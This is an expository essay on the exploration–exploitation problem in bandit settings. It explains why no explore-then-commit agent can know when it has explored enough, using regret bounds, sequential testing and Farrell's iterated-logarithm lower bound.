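# Why no agent can first learn enough and then play optimally: the unknown length of exploration

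## What would a perfect learn-then-exploit agent be?

The exploration–exploitation problem arises whenever an agent has to act in an environment that it does not yet understand and can learn about only by acting. Each action yields some reward and some information that may improve later actions. The action that looks best on present information often yields little new information, so the agent has to trade immediate reward against learning. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the mid-twentieth century under the name sequential design. Game theorists encountered it in games whose payoffs a player does not know, and computer scientists in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error.

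A learn-then-exploit agent tries to avoid the trade-off by learning first. It acts at random and keeps records until it has enough statistics to work out the best strategy, then plays that strategy for ever. If the agent lives long enough, its losses while learning are tiny next to its later rewards, so the plan would be close to perfect if the agent knew when to stop learning. But the number of observations it needs depends on facts about its surroundings that it is still trying to learn, and no program gets that number right everywhere.

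### The program and its missing line

Here is the plan as a program:

```
records ← empty
repeat
    take an action at random
    add what happened to records
until ENOUGH
best ← the strategy that would be optimal if records were exact
repeat for ever
    follow best
```

Acting at random and counting are routine. Computing `best` may take a great deal of computer time, but it is possible in principle. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent that knows its environment and its goal can find the optimal strategy by a standard search. Nobody can fill in the remaining line, `until ENOUGH`, which determines when the agent switches from learning to exploiting.

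A *learn-then-exploit agent* is an agent that runs some version of the program. At the switch it *commits*, which means that from then on it stops exploring and follows one choice. Statisticians call such rules explore-then-commit.

### Two slot machines

An agent faces two slot machines. The left one pays out one coin on 60 percent of pulls and the right one on 50 percent, but the agent knows neither figure. This is the smallest interesting *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, or "arms", each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the general version, with *k* machines in a room and a set number of pulls. Pulls are free, so the agent loses only the chance to have pulled a better machine.

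The machines are the agent's *environment*, which is whatever produces observations and rewards in response to its actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of play. "Always pull left" is a policy. The whole program above, including the switch, is also a policy, because what the agent does at each step depends only on what has happened so far. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, a paper on efficient learning in games, remark in a footnote that an agent always has a perfect exploitation policy available but has no way of knowing which one it is. Here that policy is "always pull left". Any agent could follow it from the first step, but an agent that did so without evidence would have picked it by luck.

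*Exploitation* means acting to gain reward using current information, such as pulling the machine with the higher average so far. *Exploration* means acting to gain information, such as pulling the other machine in case its average is misleading. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best machine and another, here 0.1 coins per pull. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps over which reward counts.

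*Regret* measures what ignorance costs: the expected reward lost against always taking the best action. If μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm and r₁, r₂, … are the rewards the agent actually receives, then

Regret(T) = T·μ\* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

which is the form in the lecture notes *Efficient Exploration*. Suppose the agent pulls each machine 100 times, commits to whichever paid more (tossing a coin if they tie), and plays 1,000 pulls in all. The exploration costs 100 pulls on the worse machine at 0.1 coins each, so 10 coins. In about 92 percent of runs the agent then commits to the left machine and loses nothing further. In the remaining 8 percent or so it commits to the right machine and gives up another 80 coins over the remaining 800 pulls. Averaged over all runs, the regret is about 16 coins.

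If the horizon grows to a million pulls and nothing else changes, a wrong commitment costs almost 100,000 coins, and the regret rises to roughly 7,700. Kaelbling and colleagues note that, in general, the longer the game, the worse the consequences of settling early on an inferior arm, and the more the agent should explore. So even with the same two machines, 200 pulls may be plenty for one horizon and far too few for another.

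A *stopping time* is a moment that the agent can recognise when it comes, using only what it has seen so far, such as the first time one machine is 20 coins ahead. If the agent kept pulling both machines at random forever, then with probability one there would be a last time that the averages ranked the machines wrongly, because each average settles on its true value. Committing just after that time would be safe, but it is not a stopping time, because to recognise it the agent would need to know that the averages will never cross again.

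### What "perfect" demands

Write τ for the step at which the agent commits. A learn-then-exploit agent is perfect on a class of environments (say, all pairs of machines that pay 0 or 1) if, in *every*, environment of the class,

P(τ is finite, and the agent commits to a best action) = 1.

The programmer must write the program before knowing which environment in the class the agent will face. If the programmer knew the environment first, the task would be trivial, because for any single pair of machines either "always pull left" or "always pull right" is optimal. Commitment also means that once the agent has switched from learning to exploiting, it may not occasionally go back to check the other machine.

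Agents can meet some weaker standards that people often confuse with this one. One is doing well on average over time. An agent could exploit at every step except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls whichever machine looks worse. In the first million steps it makes fewer than 20 such pulls, and once its ranking is right they lose it at most 2 coins. Its average reward approaches that of the better machine whatever the two payoffs are, even though it never settles on one machine. Lattimore and Hutter make the same distinction for environments in general. Under *strong asymptotic optimality*, the agent's expected future reward converges, in every environment of a class, to the best obtainable from its current situation. Future reward here is discounted, so each later step counts for less, often by a constant *discount factor* below 1. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires the same convergence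 only on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter explain that an agent of the strong kind must eventually stop exploring, while one of the weak kind may explore for ever at a decreasing rate.

Policies that use chance also allow an intermediate case, which is easy to mistake for perfection. *Efficient Exploration* describes policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". At each step, the agent explores with a small probability that shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often. On the two machines, the probability of pulling left tends to one and expected future reward tends to the optimum, but the agent never stops returning to the right-hand machine. A perfect learn-then-exploit agent has to make the correct pull at every step after some point.

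The other weaker standard is being nearly right with high probability. An agent may accept some probability δ, called the *error probability*, of committing to a wrong action, and an action may count as wrong only if it is worse than the best by more than some tolerance. This standard is far easier to meet for machines that pay 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true mean, implies that about 92,000 pulls of each machine are enough, whatever the true payoffs, to commit to a machine within 0.01 of the best with probability at least 99 percent. However, an agent whose machines differ by 0.005 may stay on the worse one for ever, and this still counts as success.

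Kaelbling and colleagues doubt that perfection is worth asking for. They call a guarantee of eventual optimality reassuring but useless in practice, and would often prefer an agent that quickly reaches 99 percent of the optimum to one that gets all the way there very slowly. They also criticise the near-right standard in the form that learning theorists use, where mistakes count only after an initial learning period. They argue that this is usually the wrong picture for an agent with a long life in a complex environment, and they think regret is a better measure because it counts mistakes whenever they happen. This seems sound as engineering advice. However, the learn-then-exploit plan is appealing because it promises what the strict standard requires, which is optimal play forever after a finite learning period.

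### Where the idea comes from

The dilemma of how long the first phase should last is at least as old as modern work on bandits. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave an address in Auburn, Alabama, in November 1951 and published it the following year. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024) lists sequential experimentation and multi-armed bandits among the research areas he created in the early 1950s.

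Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, starts with a problem that has no rewards. A statistician wants to estimate the difference between the means of two populations and can take *n* observations in total. The best split between the populations is in proportion to their standard deviations, which the statistician does not know. A reasonable plan is to draw a preliminary sample of size *m* from each population, estimate the ratio of the standard deviations, and divide the remaining *n* − 2*m* observations accordingly. But if *m* is small, the estimate of the ratio is poor, and if *m* is large, too few observations remain for the estimate to be of much use. Robbins adds that dilemmas of this kind are characteristic of all sequential design problems.

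He then poses essentially the two-machine problem, using two coins of unknown bias and paying a dollar for every head. He stresses that it involves "no terminal decision": the player only has to choose which coin to toss each time, and never has to announce which is better. The learn-then-exploit agent, oddly, commits itself to a final verdict that the problem doesn't require. Robbins's own solution avoids this by returning to both coins forever, at longer and longer intervals.

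Robbins's passage may not be the origin of the objection. He points to earlier work with preliminary samples, including Dodge and Romig's two-stage inspection of factory lots and Mahalanobis's 1938 survey of the land under jute in Bengal, where small pilot surveys, whose size also had to be chosen, supplied the figures for planning the large census. Robbins's claim is also weaker than the one at issue here. He asks which *m* is best when the total is fixed, and does not argue that no *m* can work in every environment.

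Game theorists studied a harder version of the problem, in which the environment contains an opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz cite Baños (1968) and Megiddo (1980) for algorithms that learn to play an unknown repeated game. Megiddo (1979), *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players*, is an earlier version of the second work. In Baños's setting, the player knows only which actions are available and sees only the resulting losses, while the opponent may know everything. Baños proved that the player can still do as well, on average over the long run, as a player with full knowledge of the game could guarantee. The rules that achieve this use one (possibly randomised) strategy for a block of rounds and may change it for the next block, and the blocks grow longer over time. Every block is finite and there is no last one, so the player never has to commit permanently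 to one strategy.

The program itself, more or less as written above, appears in the 1996 survey. Kaelbling and colleagues call it the most conceptually straightforward method: explore, keep statistics on the results of each action, then compute an optimal policy. Their name for it is *certainty equivalence*. The more general principle is to take an estimate and use it as if it were the true value, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, traces this to the literature on dynamic programming of the 1950s. The survey has three objections to the method:

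- The division between a learning phase and an acting phase is arbitrary.
- Random exploration may be dangerous, and in some environments it is hugely inefficient.
- If the environment changes after the switch, a policy based on early life can become a bad one without the agent noticing.

The first of these is the shortest form of the objection about "enough", though Kaelbling and colleagues do not develop it into a proof. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* says more bluntly that an agent that explores at random can exploit nothing until it has finished learning, "which might never occur". It is unclear who first stated the full objection, that no program can switch from exploring to exploiting at the right moment in every environment.

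The agent could instead drop the separate learning phase, update its estimates after every step, and always take the action that currently looks best. This removes the arbitrary switch but, as Kaelbling and colleagues note in their survey, ignores exploration. If the agent pulls each of the two machines once and then always chooses the one with the higher average, there is a one in five chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the left machine pays nothing on its first pull and the right machine pays a coin. The left average is then 0 and the right average can never fall back to 0, so after two pulls the agent never tries the better machine again. The survey's passage on *Greedy Strategies* describes the general problem, in which unlucky early samples make the best action look inferior and the agent stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

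These objections concern how the agent gathers its data and when it stops, so they don't make certainty equivalence a bad way to compute a policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* defends it as a simple baseline that is typically quite competitive.

### What could go on the line

The simplest rule for when to stop exploring is a fixed number of steps. The programmer writes `until 10,000 steps have passed` before the agent has seen anything, so the agent switches to exploiting at that point whether the machines' average payouts differ by half a coin or by a thousandth of a coin.

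A rule that depends on the data is more flexible. An agent that explores until one machine is 20 coins ahead can stop early if the machines are very different, but must explore longer if they are similar. Any such rule has to be a stopping time, since the agent can only act on what it has already seen.

Without either of these, the programmer can supply outside knowledge, such as an assurance that the gap is at least 0.1, or a *prior*, the probabilities the agent assigns to possible environments before it has seen anything. Kearns and Singh's E3 was the first algorithm proven to learn near-optimal behaviour efficiently in a broad class of environments. As Brafman and Tennenholtz describe it, the agent collects statistics for as long as it can do so efficiently, then computes an optimal policy from them and follows it, which is very nearly the ideal program. But according to *Efficient Exploration*,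 the basic form of E3 needs outside knowledge, because someone has to tell the agent beforehand how much reward an optimal policy would earn.

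## Can the amount of exploration be fixed in advance?

Suppose the programmer fills in the missing line with a fixed number n, so the agent pulls each of the two machines n times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, call this a fixed-design strategy. Their example is a company that shows visitors two layouts of its website for a trial period, then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month. The n needed depends on the gap between the machines' expected payoffs.

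### How many pulls a gap requires

The arithmetic is easiest if each pull pays a normally distributed amount with variance 1, which is the case Garivier and colleagues analyse. After n pulls of each machine, the difference between the two averages is also normal, with mean Δ and variance 2/n. The agent commits to the wrong machine when this difference comes out on the wrong side of zero, so

P(wrong machine) = Φ(−Δ√(n/2)),

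where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, an error probability of 1 percent requires Δ√(n/2) = 2.33, or n ≈ 10.8/Δ².

Keeping the chance of error to 1 percent takes about 1,080 pulls of each machine when the gap is 0.1, 108,000 when it is 0.01, and 10.8 million when it is 0.001. If the programmer sets n to 1,080, the chance of error is 1 percent at a gap of 0.1, but 41 percent at 0.01 and 49 percent at 0.001. However large n is, the chance of error approaches one half as the gap shrinks, so no fixed n keeps it below 1 percent, or any other figure under one half, for every pair of machines.

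No fixed n can meet the strict standard, which allows no chance of error, because Φ(−Δ√(n/2)) is never zero. This holds even if the programmer knows the gap exactly. The same is true of the original 60 and 50 percent slot machines, where the left machine could pay nothing in n pulls while the right one pays every time. The probability of this is 0.2ⁿ, which is tiny for n = 1,000 but still above zero.

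### The same problem with an unknown variance

Statisticians had a version of this result by 1940, in which the noise was unknown rather than the gap. If the payouts have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the error probability becomes Φ(−(Δ/σ)√(n/2)). For a given n, this depends only on the ratio Δ/σ, so a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 100 is as hard to detect as a gap of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1. A programmer who knows the gap but knows nothing about σ therefore can't choose n.

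Dantzig (1940), in *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis*, studied the standard test of whether a normal population with unknown standard deviation σ has a particular mean. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis, which depends on the true mean and σ. An experimenter would like to choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90 percent chance of detecting that the mean is off by one unit. Dantzig points out that this requires a likely value of σ, and that experimenters usually have only a vague notion of it and frequently none. P. L. Hsu had suggested looking for tests whose power does not depend on unknowns like σ. Dantzig proved that, for this problem and a fixed sample size, any such test is worthless because it rejects a true hypothesis as often as a false one.

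When n is fixed, a sample of n observations centred on 0 becomes harder to tell from one centred on 1 as σ grows, and in the limit any test rejects equally often in both cases. If σ has no effect on a test's power, its two rejection rates at every σ are the same as in the limit, so they are equal to each other.

Linnik, in *On the Elimination of Nuisance Parameters in Statistical Problems*, reports that the result also holds for the difference between two normal means with unknown variances, which is the two-machine case. However, a sample of fixed size can test a hypothesis about the ratio of a mean to its standard deviation. Weiss (1955), in *On Confidence Intervals of Given Length for the Mean*, states the corresponding fact about estimation. If σ is unknown, a sample whose size is fixed before sampling starts cannot guarantee a confidence interval of preset length.

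Charles Stein found a way round this in 1945, by letting a first sample set the size of a second. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate one machine's mean payout to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. The experimenter pulls it 20 times and computes the standard deviation s of the payouts. The usual multiplier for a sample of 20 is 2.09, so the total number of pulls has to be at least (2.09·s/0.1)². That is about 440 pulls if s is 1, and about 3,900 if s is 3. The experimenter then averages the payouts from all the pulls but keeps the s from the first 20. This works because, when payouts are normally distributed, s carries no information about whether the average is too high or too low, so using s to decide how many more pulls to make does not bias the result.

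Someone who knew in advance that σ was 1 would need about 385 pulls, so not knowing σ adds few pulls here. With a first sample of only two, however, the multiplier is 12.7 and the expected total is about 16,000 pulls. Moshman (1958), in *A Method for Selecting the Size of the Initial Sample*, notes that Stein gave no rule for the size of the first sample, and recommends a large one as the conservative choice when the variance is unknown. Robbins raised the same question about his preliminary sample *m*, but it is less serious here because a bad choice wastes pulls without invalidating the guarantee. Simons (1968), in *On the Cost of not Knowing the Variance*, later showed that a suitable procedure needs, on average, at most a fixed number of observations more than it would if σ were known, and that this number depends on neither σ nor the width of the interval.

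Stein's method doesn't determine how long the learn-then-exploit agent should explore, though, because the experimenter has to supply the 0.1. The first sample measures the noise but doesn't determine what precision is fine enough, and no precision is fine enough for every gap. The method doesn't extend to measuring the gap from the first sample, because it depends on s being independent of the average. The natural estimate of the gap is the difference between the two averages, which is also used to rank the machines. A lucky run that puts the wrong machine well ahead therefore makes the gap look large and further exploration look unnecessary. Whether an agent can avoid this problem by watching its data continuously is a question about stopping times rather than fixed lengths.

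### Settling for a small loss

The gaps an agent is likely to miss are small, though, so missing them loses it little. An agent that confuses two machines whose average payouts differ by 0.001 loses only 0.001 per pull. The programmer could therefore measure how much the agent loses on average instead of how often it is wrong.

After the agent commits, its expected loss at each step is the gap times the chance of having chosen wrongly, Δ·Φ(−Δ√(n/2)). Write x for Δ√(n/2). The loss is then

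√(2/n) · x·Φ(−x).

The factor x·Φ(−x) is small when x is small, and also when x is large, because Φ(−x) shrinks much faster than x grows. Its maximum is about 0.17, at x ≈ 0.75. Multiplying this maximum by √2 shows that the expected loss per step is at most about 0.24/√n, whatever the gap. If a loss of 0.01 per step is acceptable, √n = 24 is enough, so the programmer can write 576 on the missing line without knowing the gap.

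| Gap | Pulls of each machine for a 1% error | Chance of error with 576 pulls of each | Expected loss per step after committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 271 | 0.03% | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 4.5% | 0.0045 |
| 0.044 | 5,600 | 23% | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 108,000 | 43% | 0.0043 |
| 0.001 | 10.8 million | 49% | 0.0005 |

The worst gap is a middling one, about 0.044, which is large enough to matter and small enough to miss fairly often.

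Medical statisticians make a practical version of the same argument. In the usual approach to large trials, as *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* describes it, the designers fix the chance of a false positive (typically 5 percent) and the chance of missing a real effect (10 or 20 percent) for an effect of a size they choose, so they supply the gap between treatments themselves. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* argues that this can make trials larger than they need to be. In its case study, a trial designed for statistical significance had recruited more people than a good decision required. Smaller samples were more likely to miss significance, but they hardly changed the economic case for adopting the treatment.

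A fixed length of exploration can therefore be sensible, but choosing it this way depends on knowing the scale of the rewards. With standard deviation σ the bound is 0.24σ/√n, so if σ is 10, the same 576 pulls allow a loss of up to 0.1 per step, and limiting the loss to 0.01 takes 57,600 pulls. An agent that measured its losses in standard deviations could fix n without knowing σ, which fits Linnik's remark that a fixed sample can test a ratio. To limit its loss in coins, it has to know how much the payouts vary. When payouts can only be 0 or 1, the programmer already knows that σ is at most 0.5.

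If payouts have no limit, an agent can do much worse than the normal formula suggests. Suppose one machine always pays half a coin, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of paying two million coins on each pull and otherwise pays nothing. The second machine pays an average of 2 coins per pull. An agent that tries it 576 times has only about a 0.06 percent chance of seeing a jackpot. If it doesn't see one, it commits to the first machine and loses an average of 1.5 coins per pull for ever.

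The other drawback is that the agent is no longer optimal, even in the long run. The loss of 0.01 per step is an average over many runs. In any single run the agent either loses nothing or loses the whole gap at every step, so at the worst gap 23 percent of agents lose 0.044 per pull forever. A 99 percent chance of ending up with a machine within 0.01 of the best would require 108,000 pulls of each machine instead of 576. Even the average loss of 0.01 per step adds up to 10,000 coins over a million steps and keeps growing without limit. Such an agent fails even weak asymptotic optimality, because its average reward stays below the optimum by a fixed amount.

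### Tuning the length to a known horizon

If the agent will play only T steps, the accumulated loss is finite, and the programmer can weigh it against the loss from exploring. Some problems have such a horizon. The website company has a month, and *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* describes half a century of proposals for choosing a trial's size based on its "patient horizon", the number of future patients whose treatment depends on the result.

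Assume the programmer knows that the gap is at most 1. Exploring then costs at most n, because the agent pulls the worse machine n times, and the loss after committing is at most 0.24/√n per step for fewer than T steps. So

Regret(T) ≤ n + 0.24·T/√n.

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the bound is smallest at n = (0.12·T)^(2/3), or about 0.24·T^(2/3), where it equals 3n, or about 0.73·T^(2/3). For a thousand steps, the agent should pull each machine about 24 times and can expect to lose at most 73 coins. For a million steps, it should pull each machine about 2,430 times and can expect to lose at most about 7,300 coins. As the horizon grows from a thousand to a million steps, the bound per step falls from 0.073 to 0.0073 coins, although the total bound rises.

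No other fixed length improves on this by more than a constant factor. If the gap is 1, the agent loses n during exploration alone. If the gap is close to 1/√n, it loses about 0.24/√n on average at each remaining step. Lowering n reduces the loss during exploration but raises the loss afterward, and no choice of n brings both totals below the order of T^(2/3).

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a similar bound for K machines, of order T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3), and notes that n can be any value fixed before the first round. Uniform exploration looks worse with more machines because, as *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) points out, it gives each of the K machines only 1/K of the pulls, while a rule that responds to results can concentrate on the better ones. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), an agent must adapt its exploration to what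 it observes to beat T^(2/3).

The T^(2/3) bound describes a different program for each T, each with its own n, and none of these programs gets better as it keeps playing. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) interprets the bound as meaning that the method learns the best arm asymptotically, though less efficiently than it might, and that reading needs qualification. An agent with n set for a million steps that plays a billion can lose up to 4.9 million coins, compared with about 730,000 if n had been set for a billion. *Exploration and Persuasion* also gives a rule that reaches the T^(2/3) order without requiring T in advance, by exploring at step t with probability t^(−1/3), but an agent that follows it never commits to an arm.

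Work on clinical trials often arrives at a smaller figure. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) reports that most studies of trials run in two or three batches put the first batch at the order of √T, and many of those studies start from a prior. The prior accounts for the difference. If it spreads probability smoothly over the possible gaps, then the gaps that cause the most loss, those around 1/√n, have a probability of only about 1/√n. The average loss per step then falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and balancing n against T/n gives √T. In one model of this type, from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best choice for a population under about 3,000 is to run no trial and decide from the prior alone.

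Knowing the gap would help far more than knowing the horizon. Garivier and colleagues give a formula for the best n when the agent knows both. For a million steps, the best n is about 140 pulls of each machine if the gap is 0.5, 2,300 if it is 0.1, and 28,000 if it is 0.02. A programmer who expects a gap of 0.5 but meets one of 0.1 loses about 20,000 coins on average, compared with about 270 for the right n. No fixed n chosen without knowing the gap can keep regret growing only like the logarithm of T. Garivier and colleagues apply that standard when they call fixed designs "hopeless" for an unknown gap, which is too harsh if regret of order T^(2/3) is acceptable.

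## Can the agent tell from its own data when it has learned enough?

If the agent keeps pulling both machines in turn and the gap is not zero, the law of large numbers ensures that the better machine's average eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. An agent that committed at the last change of leader would always choose the better machine.

The last change of leader tends to come early. If payouts are normal with variance 1 and we treat the lead as a continuous random walk, the chance that the leader changes again after n pairs of pulls (one pull of each machine) is about 2Φ(−Δ√(n/2)), twice the chance that the wrong machine leads at n. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, the last change comes after about 200 pairs on average, but in half of all runs it comes before about 91.

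But it is not a stopping time, because if the leader changes at pair 91, the agent's records at that point are the same whether the leader will change again at pair 400 or never. The agent needs a different moment that it can recognise when it comes.

### Why no stopping time gives certainty

A natural candidate is to stop when one machine is 20 coins ahead. On the original slot machines, which pay one coin or nothing, this does very well. The lead moves by one coin whenever exactly one machine of a pair pays out. The classical gambler's-ruin formula then gives the chance that the wrong machine gets 20 ahead first. If the right machine pays out on 50 percent of pulls, the results are:

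| Left machine pays out on | Chance of committing to the wrong machine | Average pairs of pulls before committing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pulls | 0.03% | 200 |
| 55% | 1.8% | 386 |
| 51% | 31% | 760 |
| 50.1% | 48% | 800 |

Under this rule, the agent explores about four times as long when the machines are close, but a gap of 0.001 needs thousands of times more data than a gap of 0.1. If the rule required a larger lead, it would fail only at smaller gaps, though its probability of choosing the worse machine would still approach one half as the gap shrinks.

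Even at 60 and 50 percent the error isn't zero, and no rule can make it zero. In one environment, the left machine pays out on 60 percent of pulls and the right one on 50 percent. In a second environment, the figures are swapped. If the agent is perfect in the first environment, there must be some finite history of n pulls that has positive probability there and after which the agent commits to the left machine.

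That history can also occur in the second environment. Swapping the machines multiplies the probability of each result by 1.25, 1.2, 0.83 or 0.8, depending on which machine the agent pulled and whether it paid. So the whole history is at least 0.8ⁿ times as probable in the second environment as in the first, a factor that may be tiny but is positive. With the same records, the agent again commits to the left machine, which is the worse one in the second environment. An agent that is perfect in the first environment is therefore not perfect in the second.

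The proof applies however the agent chooses its pulls and decides to stop, so an agent can avoid all risk of error only by never committing. Tossing coins to make these choices doesn't help, because the coins have the same odds in both environments.

The proof assumes that any finite history that can occur in one environment can also occur in the other. (With normally distributed payouts, each exact history has probability zero, so the proof uses sets of histories instead.) The assumption fails if, for example, the programmer knows that the better machine occasionally pays two coins at once and the worse one never does. The agent can then explore until it sees a double payout and commit to that machine, certain that it is the better one. Such conclusive results exist only in special classes of environments. In ordinary noisy ones, chance can make either machine's payouts look like the other's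 for any finite time.

### The price of near-certainty

The proof shows that some error remains but not how much exploration a small error takes. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved in 1979, supplies the figure. Let P be the probabilities of histories in one environment and Q those in another. For any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P, Q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q), is the average under P of the logarithm of a history's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It measures how much evidence the agent's records contain, on average, for P against Q. If they contain little, the right-hand side is close to one half, and any rule for choosing between P and Q must often be wrong under at least one of them.

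Return to normal payouts with variance 1, and let Q be P with the machines swapped. Let E be the event that the agent fails to commit to the machine that is best under P. An agent with error probability δ in both environments has P(E) ≤ δ and Q(not E) ≤ δ, so 2δ ≥ ½·exp(−KL), which rearranges to KL ≥ log(1/(4δ)). A pull of a machine whose mean differs by Δ between the environments adds Δ²/2 to the divergence, and both machines' means differ, so each pair adds Δ². Therefore

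average number of pairs ≥ log(1/(4δ))/Δ².

For δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1 this is 322 pairs. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted error adds only about 230 more, so a permitted error of one in a million takes at least 1,243 pairs. The total grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

An agent that knows the gap can come close to this bound. As Garivier and colleagues recall, Abraham Wald showed in 1945 that a sequential test needs about log(1/δ)/Δ² pairs on average when δ is small, a quarter of what a fixed sample needs for the same guarantee. In this example, the agent stops when one machine's total is 46 coins ahead, which takes about 450 pairs on average, compared with 1,080 for the fixed-length agent. The saving is less than fourfold because an error probability of 1 percent is not very small.

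An agent that doesn't know the gap needs more pulls, because it has to rule out an environment closer to the true one than the swapped environment is. In this closer environment, both machines have means near the midpoint of the two true means, with the truly worse machine slightly ahead. Each mean differs from its true value by only Δ/2, so a pair of pulls adds Δ²/4 to the divergence instead of Δ², and the lower bound is four times as large, about 1,288 pairs. That is more than the fixed-length agent needs when it knows the gap. Garivier and colleagues cite an algorithm that reaches the corresponding figure, (8/Δ²)·log(1/δ) single pulls, as δ goes to zero.

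### Stopping with a small error, whatever the gap

Statisticians and computer scientists call the achievable version of the task *best-arm identification* with fixed confidence. The programmer chooses δ, and the agent must identify the best machine with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment of the class. The gap between the mean payoffs of the best and second-best machines can be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

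The agent cannot reliably tell when it has learned enough by running a significance test after every pair and stopping when the difference passes the 1 percent level. A single test at that level has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm when the machines are equal, but every new pair adds another chance of one. By the law of the iterated logarithm, luck alone repeatedly brings the lead between equal machines to about √(4n·log log n) after n pairs. That eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n, which is all that a standard test requires. The agent is therefore certain to stop eventually even if the machines are equal, and when the gap is tiny it picks the wrong machine almost half the time.

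The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. Suppose the agent looks at its records only after 2, 4, 8, 16 pairs and so on, and at the k-th check, after n = 2ᵏ pairs, commits only if the lead is at least

√(4n·log(k(k+1)/δ)).

The chance that the worse machine has such a lead at the k-th check is at most δ/(k(k+1)), and these chances add up to at most δ over all checks, however many there are. If the gap is not zero, the agent stops with probability one, because the expected lead grows like nΔ while the required lead grows only slightly faster than √n. With δ = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, it usually stops after 4,096 or 8,192 pairs. That is far more than 1,080, but the same program also works for a gap of 0.001 or a billionth, and it doesn't need the gap as an input.

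If the machines are exactly equal, such an agent usually explores forever. Over any finite number of pulls, equal machines give almost the same probabilities as machines where the left one is worse by a negligible amount. The agent commits to the left machine with probability at most δ when that machine is slightly worse, so the same limit holds when the machines are equal. It also holds for the right machine, so the agent stops with probability at most 2δ. *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests* (Farrell, 1964) states the same fact for a test with two separate error limits, α and β, showing that the chance of never stopping at equality is at least 1 − α − β. With both limits at 1 percent, an agent has at least a 98 percent chance of never finishing its exploration.

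Exploring forever loses no reward when the machines are equal, since either pull is as good as the other. But an agent that would almost surely explore forever at a gap of zero must also explore for a very long time at a gap just above zero. Farrell proved that for every such test, the average sample size multiplied by Δ² grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks. So no rule can manage with a constant times 1/Δ² pulls at every gap, although that would be enough if the agent knew the gap.

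### Farrell's bound

Farrell also found how much more the agent must pay. As Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, restate the result for two arms, any rule whose error is at most δ at every gap satisfies

lim sup (as Δ → 0) of E[pulls] / (Δ⁻²·log log Δ⁻²) ≥ 2 − 4δ.

Their explanation again uses the law of the iterated logarithm. Suppose the agent knows one machine's mean and samples only the other. After t pulls, a true difference of Δ between the means has contributed about tΔ to the total, while luck alone can produce about √(2t·log log t). The agent can't safely trust the total until the first quantity overtakes the second, at roughly t = 2Δ⁻²·log log Δ⁻². When Δ is small, an agent that demands less evidence will mistake luck for a difference close to half the time.

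The iterated logarithm grows very slowly. For a gap of 0.1, log log Δ⁻² is about 1.5, for 0.001 it is 2.6, and for a millionth it is 3.3. Not knowing the scale of the gap therefore lengthens exploration by far less than the factor of 1/Δ², which applies even when the agent knows the scale and is the practical obstacle.

The "lim sup" means that the bound guarantees the extra factor along some sequence of shrinking gaps, not at each gap separately. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, describe this as an obstruction across gap values. Under the doubling rule, for example, a programmer who suspects a gap of 0.01 could give half of the permitted error to the single check where a gap of that size should become visible, and spread the other half over the remaining checks. The agent would then avoid the log log factor if the guess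 was right and keep its guarantee if it was wrong, but the programmer can't favour every gap size at once.

Farrell constructed a test that attains his bound. *Asymptotic Expected Inferior Sample Size of a Sequential Test Involving Two Populations* (Cheng, 1980) gives a sequential procedure for two normal populations that is optimal in the same sense, measured by the number of observations taken from the worse population. Computer scientists returned to the question much later. Jamieson and colleagues report that an algorithm called exponential-gap elimination had already reached the log log order for many arms, and that its inventors conjectured the factor was unavoidable, a point Farrell had settled almost fifty years before.

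Jamieson and colleagues found that earlier elimination methods, despite reaching the right order, performed disappointingly in practice, even compared with sampling that doesn't adapt to the data, because they repeatedly call a subroutine with large constant factors. Their own, simpler algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the arm's average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance follows the iterated logarithm and shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more. The agent stops when it has pulled one arm more than a fixed multiple of all the others combined. Since the rule sends pulls towards whichever arm still looks best, a lopsided count is itself evidence that the agent has found the best arm.

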